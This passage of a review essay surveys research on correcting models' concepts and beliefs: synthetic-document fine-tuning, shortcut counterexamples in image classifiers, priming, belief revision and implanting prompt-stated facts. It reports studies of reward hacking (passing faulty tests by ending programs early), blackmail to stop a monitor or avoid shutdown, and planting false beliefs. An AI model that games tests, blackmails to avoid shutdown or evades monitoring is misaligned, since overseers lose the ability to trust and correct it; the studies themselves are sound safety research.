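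The claims about cakes and gravity are purely factual, whereas a concept such as harm also affects what a model approves of and does. Documents can influence behaviour without demonstrating it. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to cheat on its reward (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Whether the models then cheated more or less depended on what the documents claimed. Anthropic also trains Claude with synthetic documents about its constitution, examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning.

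Training on synthetic documents doesn't always change how a model behaves on practical tasks. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on such documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed the sentiment of their answers to direct questions on these subjects, but not their behaviour on practical tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. In a separate experiment, models trained on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did behave differently on a practical task, a test of gender bias. The two experiments used different subjects and tasks, so the type of training may not explain the difference in results.

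In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) set a harder test by examining how an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, apparently because they associate cheating with bad conduct in general. Earlier researchers found that this spread largely stops if the training prompt says the cheating is acceptable. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could implant the same idea beforehand.

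Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. After training on them, Llama 3.3 70B passed a set of belief-depth tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It described reward hacking favourably, continued to do so in debates, and gave more favourable assessments of its own cheating. Jose and Stastny then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass these tests by cheating, for example by ending the program before they ran.

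The documents made the models behave worse. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combined ten measures of bad behaviour, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents had greatly increased bad behaviour in one scenario, where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Even without that scenario, learning to cheat raised the score by 0.134 in models trained on the documents and by only 0.033 in the others. But putting the same idea in the prompt during reinforcement learning kept bad behaviour close to the level of models that never cheated.

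Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to break an association the model had already formed in pre-training. To check this, they wrote another 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat hardly changed the original model's ethical answers, but it made a model trained on these documents clearly more consequentialist. Li and colleagues' cheese experiment also added a new association rather than breaking an old one.

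The contrast between new and existing associations is only one possible explanation of these results. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, and they suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct that they were meant to weaken. A larger or more specific set of documents might have weakened it. The result still undermines belief-depth tests as a final check on a correction, because the model answered, reasoned and argued as if cheating were acceptable, but when it learned to cheat, it generalised as if cheating were wrong.

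### Removing a false belief

Nearly all these experiments trained a falsehood into a model that already had the correct information or had none on the subject. An overseer usually wants to replace a falsehood with the truth. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts, but only as a comparison for the false ones in their stricter probe. They also acknowledge that they studied isolated facts, while many safety applications would need connected systems of belief or values.

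Removing a falsehood could be easier in some ways. A true correction agrees with most of what the model has already learned, so a model that examined it critically should find support for it, as the gravity model did for the inverse-square law. Evidence the model encounters later, such as in a web search, would also tend to strengthen the correction.

A mistake that survives pre-training may be repeated in a lot of the training text, as common misconceptions are. The best predictor of success in these experiments was the probability the original model assigned to the new claim, and a model with a firm false belief will assign a low probability to the correction. Corrections might therefore be hardest to implant where the model is most confidently wrong, and an overseer should expect to need more documents, and more varied ones, in those cases.

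## Training experiments with counterexamples, surprising texts and intermediate steps

A counterexample is a training case on which a mistaken concept gives the wrong answer. It is the closest equivalent in training to the anomalies that teachers show students. Researchers have tested counterexamples extensively on image classifiers because they can control which features of a picture appear with which label.

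### How a classifier learns a shortcut

A classifier can tell cows from camels by the grass or sand they stand on, just as it can recognise wolves by the snow behind them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) explains that backgrounds tend to have simple features and fill much of the picture, so they may be easier for a network to learn than an animal's shape. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. The test photographs often come from the same source as the training ones, so the shortcut works on them too and nobody notices the fault. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital's X-rays instead of the patients' lungs.

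Roder and Schweighofer ran experiments on Waterbirds, a standard set of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 240 are counterexamples, meaning landbirds on water or waterbirds on land. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on all the pictures got 74.9% right on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier trained without the 240 counterexamples got 33.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the second classifier was often going by the background instead of the bird.

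The researchers then made their own counterexamples. They roughly labelled the bird and the background in 287 pictures and trained a second network to separate the two. They cut out every bird, filled in the hole it left, and pasted the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Accuracy in the worst group rose to about 92%, although the original training set contained no counterexamples. Adding more generic variety, by blending pictures together and changing their colours, instead lowered worst-group accuracy below its original level, to 15.9%. This agrees with the CoinRun experiments, where even endless variation in the levels didn't help until the coin's position varied too.

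### Correcting the reasons for an answer

An early study tried to correct a classifier's reasons as well as its answers. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, put a small grey patch in one corner of each image in a clothing dataset. The shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images scored 97% in training and 48% on the test.

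The researchers used a program that estimates which parts of a picture contributed to an answer. A simulated user marked the patch as irrelevant, and the researchers added copies of each training picture with the same label but random pixels in the patch. Test accuracy rose to 82% with one copy per picture and to 85% with three. Five copies did no better.

The simplest kind of classifier shows why this works. Suppose it adds up two features, the garment φ₁ and the patch φ₂, to get a score

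$$f = w_1\varphi_1 + w_2\varphi_2 + b$$

If two copies of a picture differ only in the patch, their scores differ by w₂ times the difference in φ₂. Both copies have the same label, so training pushes their scores together. The scores can be equal for every possible patch only if w₂ is zero.

Schramowski and colleagues also tried penalising the network for using the wrong part of the picture. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), a thesis, had explored this approach of penalising explanations that conflict with expert knowledge as well as wrong answers. Leaving out some standard terms, training minimises

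$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In it, y is 1 for the correct class k of picture n and 0 for the other classes, and ŷ is the probability the network assigns to each class. In the second sum, A is 1 where the user has marked part d of the picture as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the network's output would change if that part changed slightly, so the second sum penalizes the network for being sensitive to parts marked as irrelevant. λ sets the size of this penalty. This method also reached 85%.

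The researchers then turned to a real problem, telling healthy sugar beet leaves from infected ones. Discs cut from the leaves lay on agar, a nutrient jelly, and the camera recorded many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera does. A network classified 99% correctly, which seemed suspiciously good. To identify infected leaves, it used the agar even when the leaf had visible disease spots. The agar under infected leaves differed slightly from the agar under healthy ones. A biologist marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant, and after retraining, the network relied on the leaf and often on the spots.

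The corrected network's accuracy on the original kind of test picture fell to 95%, because the agar still predicted the answer there and the network now relied on it less. When the researchers replaced the background of the test pictures with an average colour, the corrected network scored 82% and the uncorrected one 50%. With a different replacement colour, the gap was much smaller, 87% to 81%. A similar network trained on ordinary colour photographs never fully stopped using the background.

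Marking a reason as wrong is closer to a refutation text than to an anomaly, since it identifies the mistake directly. But it doesn't give the network a correct explanation to replace the mistake. The method depends on the program reporting the network's reasons accurately and on the expert knowing which reasons are good. In the clothing experiment, the simulated user never made a mistake.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

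Background swapping requires someone to suspect the background. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the classifier itself to discover what is wrong. A program alters a picture as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, who can be a person, compares the two pictures and judges whether the feature that matters has changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training set with the original picture's label.

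For example, a classifier may have learned to recognise blond hair partly by whether the person is a woman. When the program alters a picture of a blond woman until the classifier labels it "not blond", the result may show a blond man. The teacher can see that the hair is still blond, so the picture becomes a counterexample.

The table gives accuracy before and after this treatment, averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut. Guessing would score 50%.

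| Task | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Is the person smiling? | A copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Is the person blond? | Whether the person is a man or a woman | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | The hospital's way of preparing slides | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

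In most of these experiments the teacher was a second model trained on data without the shortcut, but a human teacher was also effective on the squares. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the improvement came from the teacher's judgement and not just from extra pictures. The classifier also came to base its answers on different features. Before the treatment, the program could reverse an answer about a square by altering the background, but afterwards it had to alter the square.

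This partly answers the objection that an overseer can't write a case to expose a confusion nobody has thought of, because here the overseer only has to recognise a mistake when it appears. The approach still depends on a program that can produce convincing alterations. With one alternative program, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1%.

Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others in a harder setting, with only 800 training pictures for most tasks and eight in each group that broke the shortcut. The uncorrected network for the squares classified all its training pictures correctly, including the counterexamples, but got only 1.8% of new pictures right in its worst group. It had apparently memorised the counterexamples as exceptions and kept the shortcut for everything else, much as a person can protect a theory by making a peripheral change.

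There were 16 such counterexamples, or 2% of the training set. The same share was enough to change the behaviour of the CoinRun agent and the trading clerk, so the percentage matters less than having enough different cases that memorising them is harder than learning the right concept.

Memorised counterexamples can also make a later correction less effective. One method retrains only the last layer of the network on a small set with equal numbers from every group. On the squares, it raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 52.1%. Delzer and Bender point out that the networks usually already classified those 32 pictures perfectly, so the retraining had almost nothing to correct. The method normally uses fresh pictures, but they did not use any in this test.

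Generating counterexamples from the classifier's own mistakes gave the best average accuracy in six of the nine comparisons. On one version of the cancer data, however, average accuracy didn't improve, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender helped develop the method, so their test of it is not independent.

These experiments may exaggerate how common such faults are, because researchers often create or strengthen the shortcut themselves. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) studies a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, where the known shortcut is the fireboat's jet of water. After training on the ordinary photographs, the classifier got at least 99.6% of new ones right, so the researchers had to create the fault by removing the fireboats without a detectable jet from the training set. But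 training on a vast range of pictures doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Roder and Schweighofer found that CLIP, a large general-purpose image model, got only 31.5% right in its worst group on Waterbirds without being trained on that dataset.

### When a new text affects unrelated answers

Shortcuts persist when a correction doesn't spread far enough, but new information can also spread too far in a language model. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on a text that associates joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the models sometimes said that sand, polluted water or human skin was vermilion. The researchers call this effect priming, after the psychological term for how exposure to one thing influences a person's response to the next.

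The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords. The keywords were colours, places, jobs and foods, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". Each keyword's texts ranged from true facts through fantastical stories and falsehoods to sentences with their words in random order. They tested each text separately. While a model was training on ordinary material in batches of eight, they replaced one item in each batch with that text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row.

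They then measured two things:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_j\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k\mid T_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k\mid T_j)}\right], \qquad S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k\mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(k\mid c)}$$

Here k is the keyword, c is the part of the text that leads up to it, and each T is the start of an unrelated sentence on the same theme, such as one about the colour of sand. P is the probability the model gives the keyword as the next word, before or after training. The priming score is the average ratio over the unrelated sentences, and the memorisation score is the same ratio for the text itself. If the probability of "vermilion" in the sentence about sand rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, for instance, the ratio is 100, even though the model would still rarely choose the word. But when Sun and colleagues let a model write freely, they confirmed that keywords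 with higher scores appeared more often.

They tested whether eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length and readability, could predict priming. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original context. If that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, the keyword tended to appear in unrelated answers, and if it was higher there was very little priming. The pattern held in three model families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama), in two sizes of PaLM 2, and in both fine-tuning and continued pre-training.

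When the researchers inserted a text only once every 20 batches, the pattern was already clear after three presentations. Developers usually train in much larger batches, where a single text has less influence on each update, so three presentations may not be enough in practice. Priming was much weaker on themes other than the text's own. For example, a text about vermilion had far less effect on answers about countries or jobs.

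Sun and colleagues say it is still unknown why surprising words cause more priming. One possible explanation is that the model has to change more to learn them. In PaLM 2, the scores for learning and priming did rise together over the first five training steps, but in Gemma and Llama they did not, so this can't be the general explanation. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the researchers put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them.

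These results are compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that implausible claims were harder to implant, because priming isn't a sign of belief. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used a claim where it was relevant, while Sun and colleagues measured how often a word appeared where it was irrelevant. A surprising text could fail to produce a deep belief and still make its keyword appear in the wrong places, so an overseer should check a correction for both faults. After teaching a model that whales are mammals, for example, the overseer could check for the second fault by asking whether sharks are mammals too.

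### Stepping-stone texts

If a surprising keyword causes priming, making it less surprising should reduce the effect. Sun and colleagues tested this by having Gemini rewrite texts so that related words led up to the keyword. One original text claimed that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The "stepping-stone" version said that a ripe banana is not yellow but mostly a bright red-orange, "more accurately described as vermilion". Both versions make the same claim, but in the second the preceding words make "vermilion" easy to predict.

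In effect, the rewrite splits one large surprise into smaller ones. Suppose the model assigns "vermilion" a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the original sentence. In the new version, it might assign "red-orange" 1 in 500 and then "vermilion" 1 in 200. The two probabilities multiply to the same 1 in 100,000, but neither is below the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

The researchers rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming for each of the 12 keywords. The rewrites reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original claim. Ordinary paraphrases and texts that described the claim's consequences reduced priming less. This suggests that the intermediate words helped, beyond the benefit of training on the claim in another form. But the score counts only the keyword, so it would not detect whether the model had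 started to call sand red-orange instead of vermilion.

### Discarding the largest changes to the weights

Sun and colleagues found another remedy by accident. After 20 training steps, they reset the 8% of weights that had changed most to their values before those steps. This reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, while memorisation stayed largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Priming fell by about 70% in Gemma and 50% in Llama.

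When the researchers kept only the largest 15% of changes, both memorisation and priming survived. When they kept the next largest 15% instead, the model still memorised the text but showed less priming.

Sun and colleagues don't know why. One possibility is that many small changes store the text redundantly, while a few large ones spread a word to every sentence on its theme. They mention a possible connection with clipping, a technique from privacy research that limits how much any one example can change a model. The cut-off seems to matter, since discarding 4% of the changes reduced priming only mildly. The method might also discard changes an overseer wants, because a correction that should affect many answers, such as a new concept of harm, might depend on the largest changes.

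### Stepping stones and bridging analogies

A stepping-stone text resembles a bridging analogy, because both insert something between two ideas that the learner can't easily connect, but their aims are opposite. The flexible board in the lesson about the book on the table helps an idea spread from springs to tables, while "red-orange" in the banana text is meant to keep "vermilion" from spreading to sand.

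The memorisation test is also much less demanding than a tutor would be. It checks whether the model can supply the keyword after the original text, but not whether it would draw a vermilion banana or expect banana ice cream to be red. The experiment didn't test the model on new cases, as Kapon and diSessa did with their students, so it doesn't show that small steps help a model to understand a new idea.

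One experiment could measure whether a model applies a correction to all the relevant cases and no others. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a blunt statement that whales are mammals and another on text with intermediate steps, then ask each copy why whales come to the surface and what sharks are.

### How models acquire misconceptions

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to make students' algebra errors and studied how far a mistake spreads. Such models could help train teachers. A typical error is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 4) becomes 6x + 4 instead of 6x + 12. The researchers wrote a program that generates equations of 16 types, with step-by-step solutions that are either correct or contain a particular error.

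The researchers used three small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. They first trained each model on 2,000 correct solutions for every type of equation, until it solved at least 90% of new ones. They then trained copies on between 100 and 3,200 examples of a single misconception. They wanted the models to behave like a student who mishandles brackets but can still solve equations without them. But as the models learned the error, they got worse at every type of problem, including those where the error couldn't arise.

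As with the stamped files, the training examples fitted more than one rule, because none of them showed where the misconception should stop. Earlier training on correct solutions did not stop the models from applying the misconception too widely. The researchers had to mix in correct examples, and for most misconceptions as few as one correct example for every four wrong ones was enough. The models then reproduced the error 90 to 95% of the time where it applied and recovered most of their accuracy elsewhere.

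Training on ten misconceptions at once had a different result. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models learned the errors, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%, even though the training data contained no correct examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of error helped the models tell correct from incorrect reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a model can ignore the instruction about how to solve the problem when it is trained on one error, but has to use it when trained on ten. Learning ten errors took a lot of data, though. With 80 examples of each, only one of the ten reached 90%.

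The worked steps were essential. When the researchers trained the models on wrong final answers alone, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, however many examples they saw. For example, a student who solves 3(2x + 4) = 30 by multiplying only the first term by 3 gets x = 13/3 instead of x = 3, but the wrong answer alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

These experiments taught models mistakes instead of correcting them, and errors in algebra are more clear-cut than a faulty concept of harm. If corrections work the same way, an overseer who trains a model to answer harmless questions that contain alarming verbs should also include harmful questions with similar verbs, which the model must still refuse. The examples should also include the reasoning that separates the two kinds of question, because a model can learn little about the boundary from a bare "answer"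 or "refuse", just as it can learn little about the brackets from 13/3 alone.

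## Corrections given in the prompt or in conversation

An overseer can correct a model by writing "whales are mammals" in the prompt, without the data, computing time or access to the weights that fine-tuning needs. The model can use the correction in its next answer. The correction doesn't change the weights, so its effect lasts only while it is in the conversation. This is why the GPT models that adopted a word's new definition went back to its usual meaning once the redefinition was gone.

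Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into later ones, so a correction can outlast the conversation it came from. Other text can also have lasting effects. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after exposure to 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy.

A sentence in the prompt can also act as an instruction. A chemistry student whose teacher says "assume that burning releases phlogiston" can work out the consequences without believing it. A model whose answer agrees with a correction may be doing the same thing.

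### Conceptual change texts for chatbots

In *Examining chatbot-generated responses on heat and temperature*, Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş (2026) gave three chatbots the kind of text that teachers give to students. In November 2023 they put 20 questions from a test designed for trainee physics teachers to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. Each question asked for an answer, a reason and a confidence rating for both. The chatbots always gave confident ratings, so the researchers scored only the answers and reasons, and counted a response as correct if both were right.

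They then supplied conceptual change texts, which are refutation texts built around Posner's four conditions. One text discusses whether heat and temperature are the same thing, and suggests that some people think so because everyday speech uses the two words interchangeably. It explains that heat is energy moving between objects at different temperatures, then applies this to a cold bottle of water in a warm kitchen and a metal ruler with a candle under one end. Six days after the first test, the researchers asked the 20 questions again.

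| Chatbot | Correct before | Correct after | Misconceptions before | Misconceptions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 18 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Bard | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Bard's total rose by only one because it gained three correct answers and lost two. A chatbot's answers to a few questions can evidently change for no clear reason. ChatGPT-3.5 gained five correct answers and lost none, which is more promising, but the researchers didn't have a chatbot take the test twice without the texts for comparison.

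ChatGPT-4's one misconception was that equal amounts of heat bring different substances to the same final temperature. In the question that exposed it, a sausage sandwich and a cheese sandwich start at the same temperature and give off the same amount of heat. Their internal energies must fall by the same amount, but their temperatures can end up different. ChatGPT-4 said that their temperatures and internal energies were the same. When the researchers told it that substances at the same temperature can have different internal energies, it accepted this but still couldn't answer the question correctly.

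ChatGPT-3.5 had a similar problem. When asked what must be equal for different foods that have been in a refrigerator for a long time, it answered their internal energy instead of their temperature. It could define heat, temperature and internal energy correctly, but gave inconsistent answers when applying the definitions. This looks like the potemkin understanding that Mancoridis and colleagues later measured.

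The experiment doesn't show that any chatbot's concept changed. Both tests and the texts were on the same chat page, so the texts may still have been in the chatbots' context during the retest. A six-day interval tests a student's memory, but a model's weights don't change between two messages. Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş chose the interval partly because the chatbots had indicated that fixing inaccuracies might take several days or a week, but a chatbot's description of how it learns is poor evidence of how it does. The researchers describe the texts as a guide for the responses, not as training. If the texts caused ChatGPT-3.5's improvement, the model was therefore most likely using text that was still in its context. Repeating the questions in a new conversation without the texts would have been a better test of whether the improvement lasted.

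### The rules of rational revision

A model should at least handle a correction sensibly, whether or not it believes the correction. The standard account of how to do this is AGM, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in a 1985 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM treats a person's beliefs as a set K that includes everything that follows logically from them. K + p is the set after the person adds a new claim p and everything that then follows. K ∗ p is the set after the person also removes whatever they must to keep it consistent.

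The table illustrates six rules that *AGM-Bench* (2026) uses to test language models. In the examples, a visitor to an aquarium believes that the animal in a tank is a shark, that sharks have gills and that the tank holds seawater. A keeper then says that the animal is a dolphin. Inclusion and Vacuity only constrain a revision when the new claim is compatible with the old beliefs, so in their examples the keeper instead says that the animal is called Max.

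| Rule | Statement | What the visitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Success | $p \in K * p$ | Believe that the animal is a dolphin |
| Consistency | $K * p$ is consistent if p is | Stop believing that it is a shark |
| Inclusion | $K * p \subseteq K + p$ | Not also conclude that Max is tame |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K * p = K + p$ | Add the name and lose no other belief |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then $K * p = K * q$ | Respond in the same way to "it isn't a shark" and "it's false that it's a shark" |
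| Preservation | Unrelated beliefs stay the same | Still believe that the tank holds seawater |

The basic AGM rules don't guarantee that unrelated beliefs survive a contradiction. A visitor who learns that the animal is a dolphin could follow all the rules and still forget everything except the new claim and its consequences. The rules also leave open whether the visitor should still believe that the animal has gills, unless the visitor knows that dolphins have none. Some later theories list basic beliefs separately and automatically drop any conclusion that has lost its support. An overseer who corrects a category also wants the system to drop the conclusions it drew from that category.

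Darwiche and Pearl added rules for several revisions in a row. One of them is

$$\text{If } q \text{ implies } \neg p, \text{ then } (K * p) * q = K * q$$

If the keeper now says the animal is a porpoise, not a dolphin, the visitor should end up with the same beliefs as if the keeper had said "porpoise" in the first place.

*AGM-Bench* tests both groups of rules on seven models, using 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting it, but they systematically broke Inclusion and Preservation. After several revisions, they often kept using information that a later message had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. In the aquarium example, a model would still plan for a dolphin but drop the belief about seawater. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled a single revision better than standard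 chat models did, but got worse faster over a series of revisions. Both reasoning models are now old, so these results may not hold for current models.

Success is the most controversial of the basic rules, because a person may reasonably refuse to believe a very implausible claim. A high score on it therefore isn't always good. A model that went along with everything in its prompt would score perfectly, whether it believed the claims or was only following instructions.

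### Losing a conclusion along with a reason

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, studied how models lose beliefs they should keep. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. For example, candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. All ten models tested could answer such questions perfectly. Then the user withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice because B has the highest score, but in cases like this the models were right only 46.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% when the withdrawal meant that a different candidate should win.

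The models often seemed to treat the withdrawal of one reason as grounds to abandon the conclusion. They may also have taken the withdrawal as a hint that their answer was wrong. Writing a short reason before answering raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 percentage points on average across four tasks. Fine-tuning helped much more within a task, but the benefit carried over only modestly to other tasks.

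These were open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, so the strongest current models may do better. *Belief Revision* (Wilie and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the problem after testing about 30 models. Those that were good at updating their conclusions often did worse when no update was needed. An overseer who tests a correction only on cases where the answer should change could miss this fault.

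A retraction is harder to handle in a conversation in one respect, because the withdrawn sentence is still there and the model has to ignore it while using the sentences around it. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, measured this with puzzles in which the model lists every rule that fits a series of examples, or every fault that could explain the readings from an electrical circuit. A program works out the exact answer at each step. When a message corrected an earlier piece of evidence, Qwen3.5-9B failed on 60% of the rule puzzles and 63% of the circuit puzzles. The test was strict, since a single mistake across three attempts counted as a failure.

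When a prompt explained how to keep track of the evidence, this model's failures on rule puzzles rose to 69%. Reinforcement learning on rule puzzles reduced those failures to 8%. It also reduced failures on the circuit puzzles to 21%, although the model had not trained on circuits. A model's ability to use a correction in its prompt therefore depends partly on its weights, and training can improve that ability.

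### A model trained to believe its prompt

Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact stated in its prompt. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of claims. If a model believed its prompt, researchers could change its beliefs by changing a sentence, for example to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

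The researchers had Claude models invent about 10,000 false facts and write documents in which each fact was true. In training, each document followed a tag containing its fact, and only the document's tokens were scored. Since the facts kept changing, the model could learn to write as if whatever was in the tag were true. The researchers added some true facts so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, so that the model would use the fact only where it mattered.

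They then filled the tag with facts the model had never trained on. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

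The same program generated both the training and test facts, which probably made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90% of the time after training on 1,000 or more facts, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt, so it seems to have learned mainly to follow the tag.

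Even the smaller model sometimes attributed a fact to "the provided facts" before using it. This happened most with events after its knowledge cutoff, perhaps because it couldn't attribute them to its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt as the source.

The trained models were less likely to maintain the false fact when a user disagreed. In one test, the user asks whether the fact is accurate, then objects that reliable sources contradict it, and finally claims to have checked them and tells the model to correct itself. The original model maintained the false fact to the end in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% after training on documents and 55% after reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned on a single fact maintained it even more often. Models were least likely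 to maintain claims that contradict basic knowledge and claims about events after the cutoff.

A small experiment with the 27-billion-weight model suggests that an instruction can affect behaviour more than the same words presented as a fact. The model played an email assistant that could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it did so in 11 of 60 runs. When the system prompt, which sets up the assistant, gave it the goal of putting practical results above ethics, the number rose to 23 of 60. When the tag presented the same goal as a fact about the assistant, the number was 14. The comparison is rough because there were so few runs.

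### Reading falsity with the Jacobian lens

A model that never mentions its prompt might believe the fact, or it might have learned to keep quiet about where the fact came from. To look for a difference, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a tool for translating a model's activations into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it by

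$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t. The derivative measures how a small change to these activations would change the final layer's activations at the same token or a later one. Averaging the derivative over many tokens and texts gives the matrix J, which captures what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output and leaves out effects specific to one sentence. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J, rescale it (norm), and apply $W_U$, the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

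The lens produces a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, even if it doesn't say them. If a model repeats a claim but "false" and "wrong" appear near the top of the list, the model has probably registered the claim as false. The lens identifies only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it can miss a doubt that takes a phrase to express.

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the lens's top ten words were on a list of English and Chinese terms for falsity and confusion. Just after the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words across the middle layers for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The model trained to believe its prompt averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens no longer distinguished false facts from true ones. A model fine-tuned on one false fact gave 0.006 for that fact but 0.324 for false facts it hadn't trained on.

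A low reading shows that the model isn't flagging the claim as false in a way the lens can detect. It doesn't prove that the model believes the claim, because a model that had stopped checking the contents of the tag would probably give the same reading. One of the researchers' checks partly supports this doubt. When other false statements were put in the system prompt without a tag, the reading was 1.74 in the original model but between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Training had evidently weakened the signal for false statements in the prompt generally. Fitting a new lens to each trained model didn't change the results, so the fall wasn't just due to an outdated lens.

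The readings also only partly matched the model's behaviour. After reinforcement learning, the higher a fact's falsity reading, the less likely the model was to maintain that fact when a user objected. There was no such relationship before reinforcement learning.

Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge a further problem with the reinforcement learning, which is that the reward was almost the same as their main measure of belief. A model could earn it by believing the fact or by learning not to mention the tag, and the score would be high either way. Their other tests used different kinds of question, but most still counted silence about the prompt as a sign of belief. Training against a measure therefore makes a good result on it less trustworthy. An overseer who rewards a model for no longer sounding as if it has the old concept runs the same risk, and should keep some tests out of training.

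### When a correction in the prompt is enough

If an overseer writes every prompt and the task is to classify cases, a correction in the prompt is often enough. It doesn't need to last, because the overseer can include it each time. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that models generally followed an explicit definition over associations learned in training, though this varied with the model and the task. GPT-6-astra's near-perfect use of redefined words suggests that the strongest current models are very good at following such definitions.

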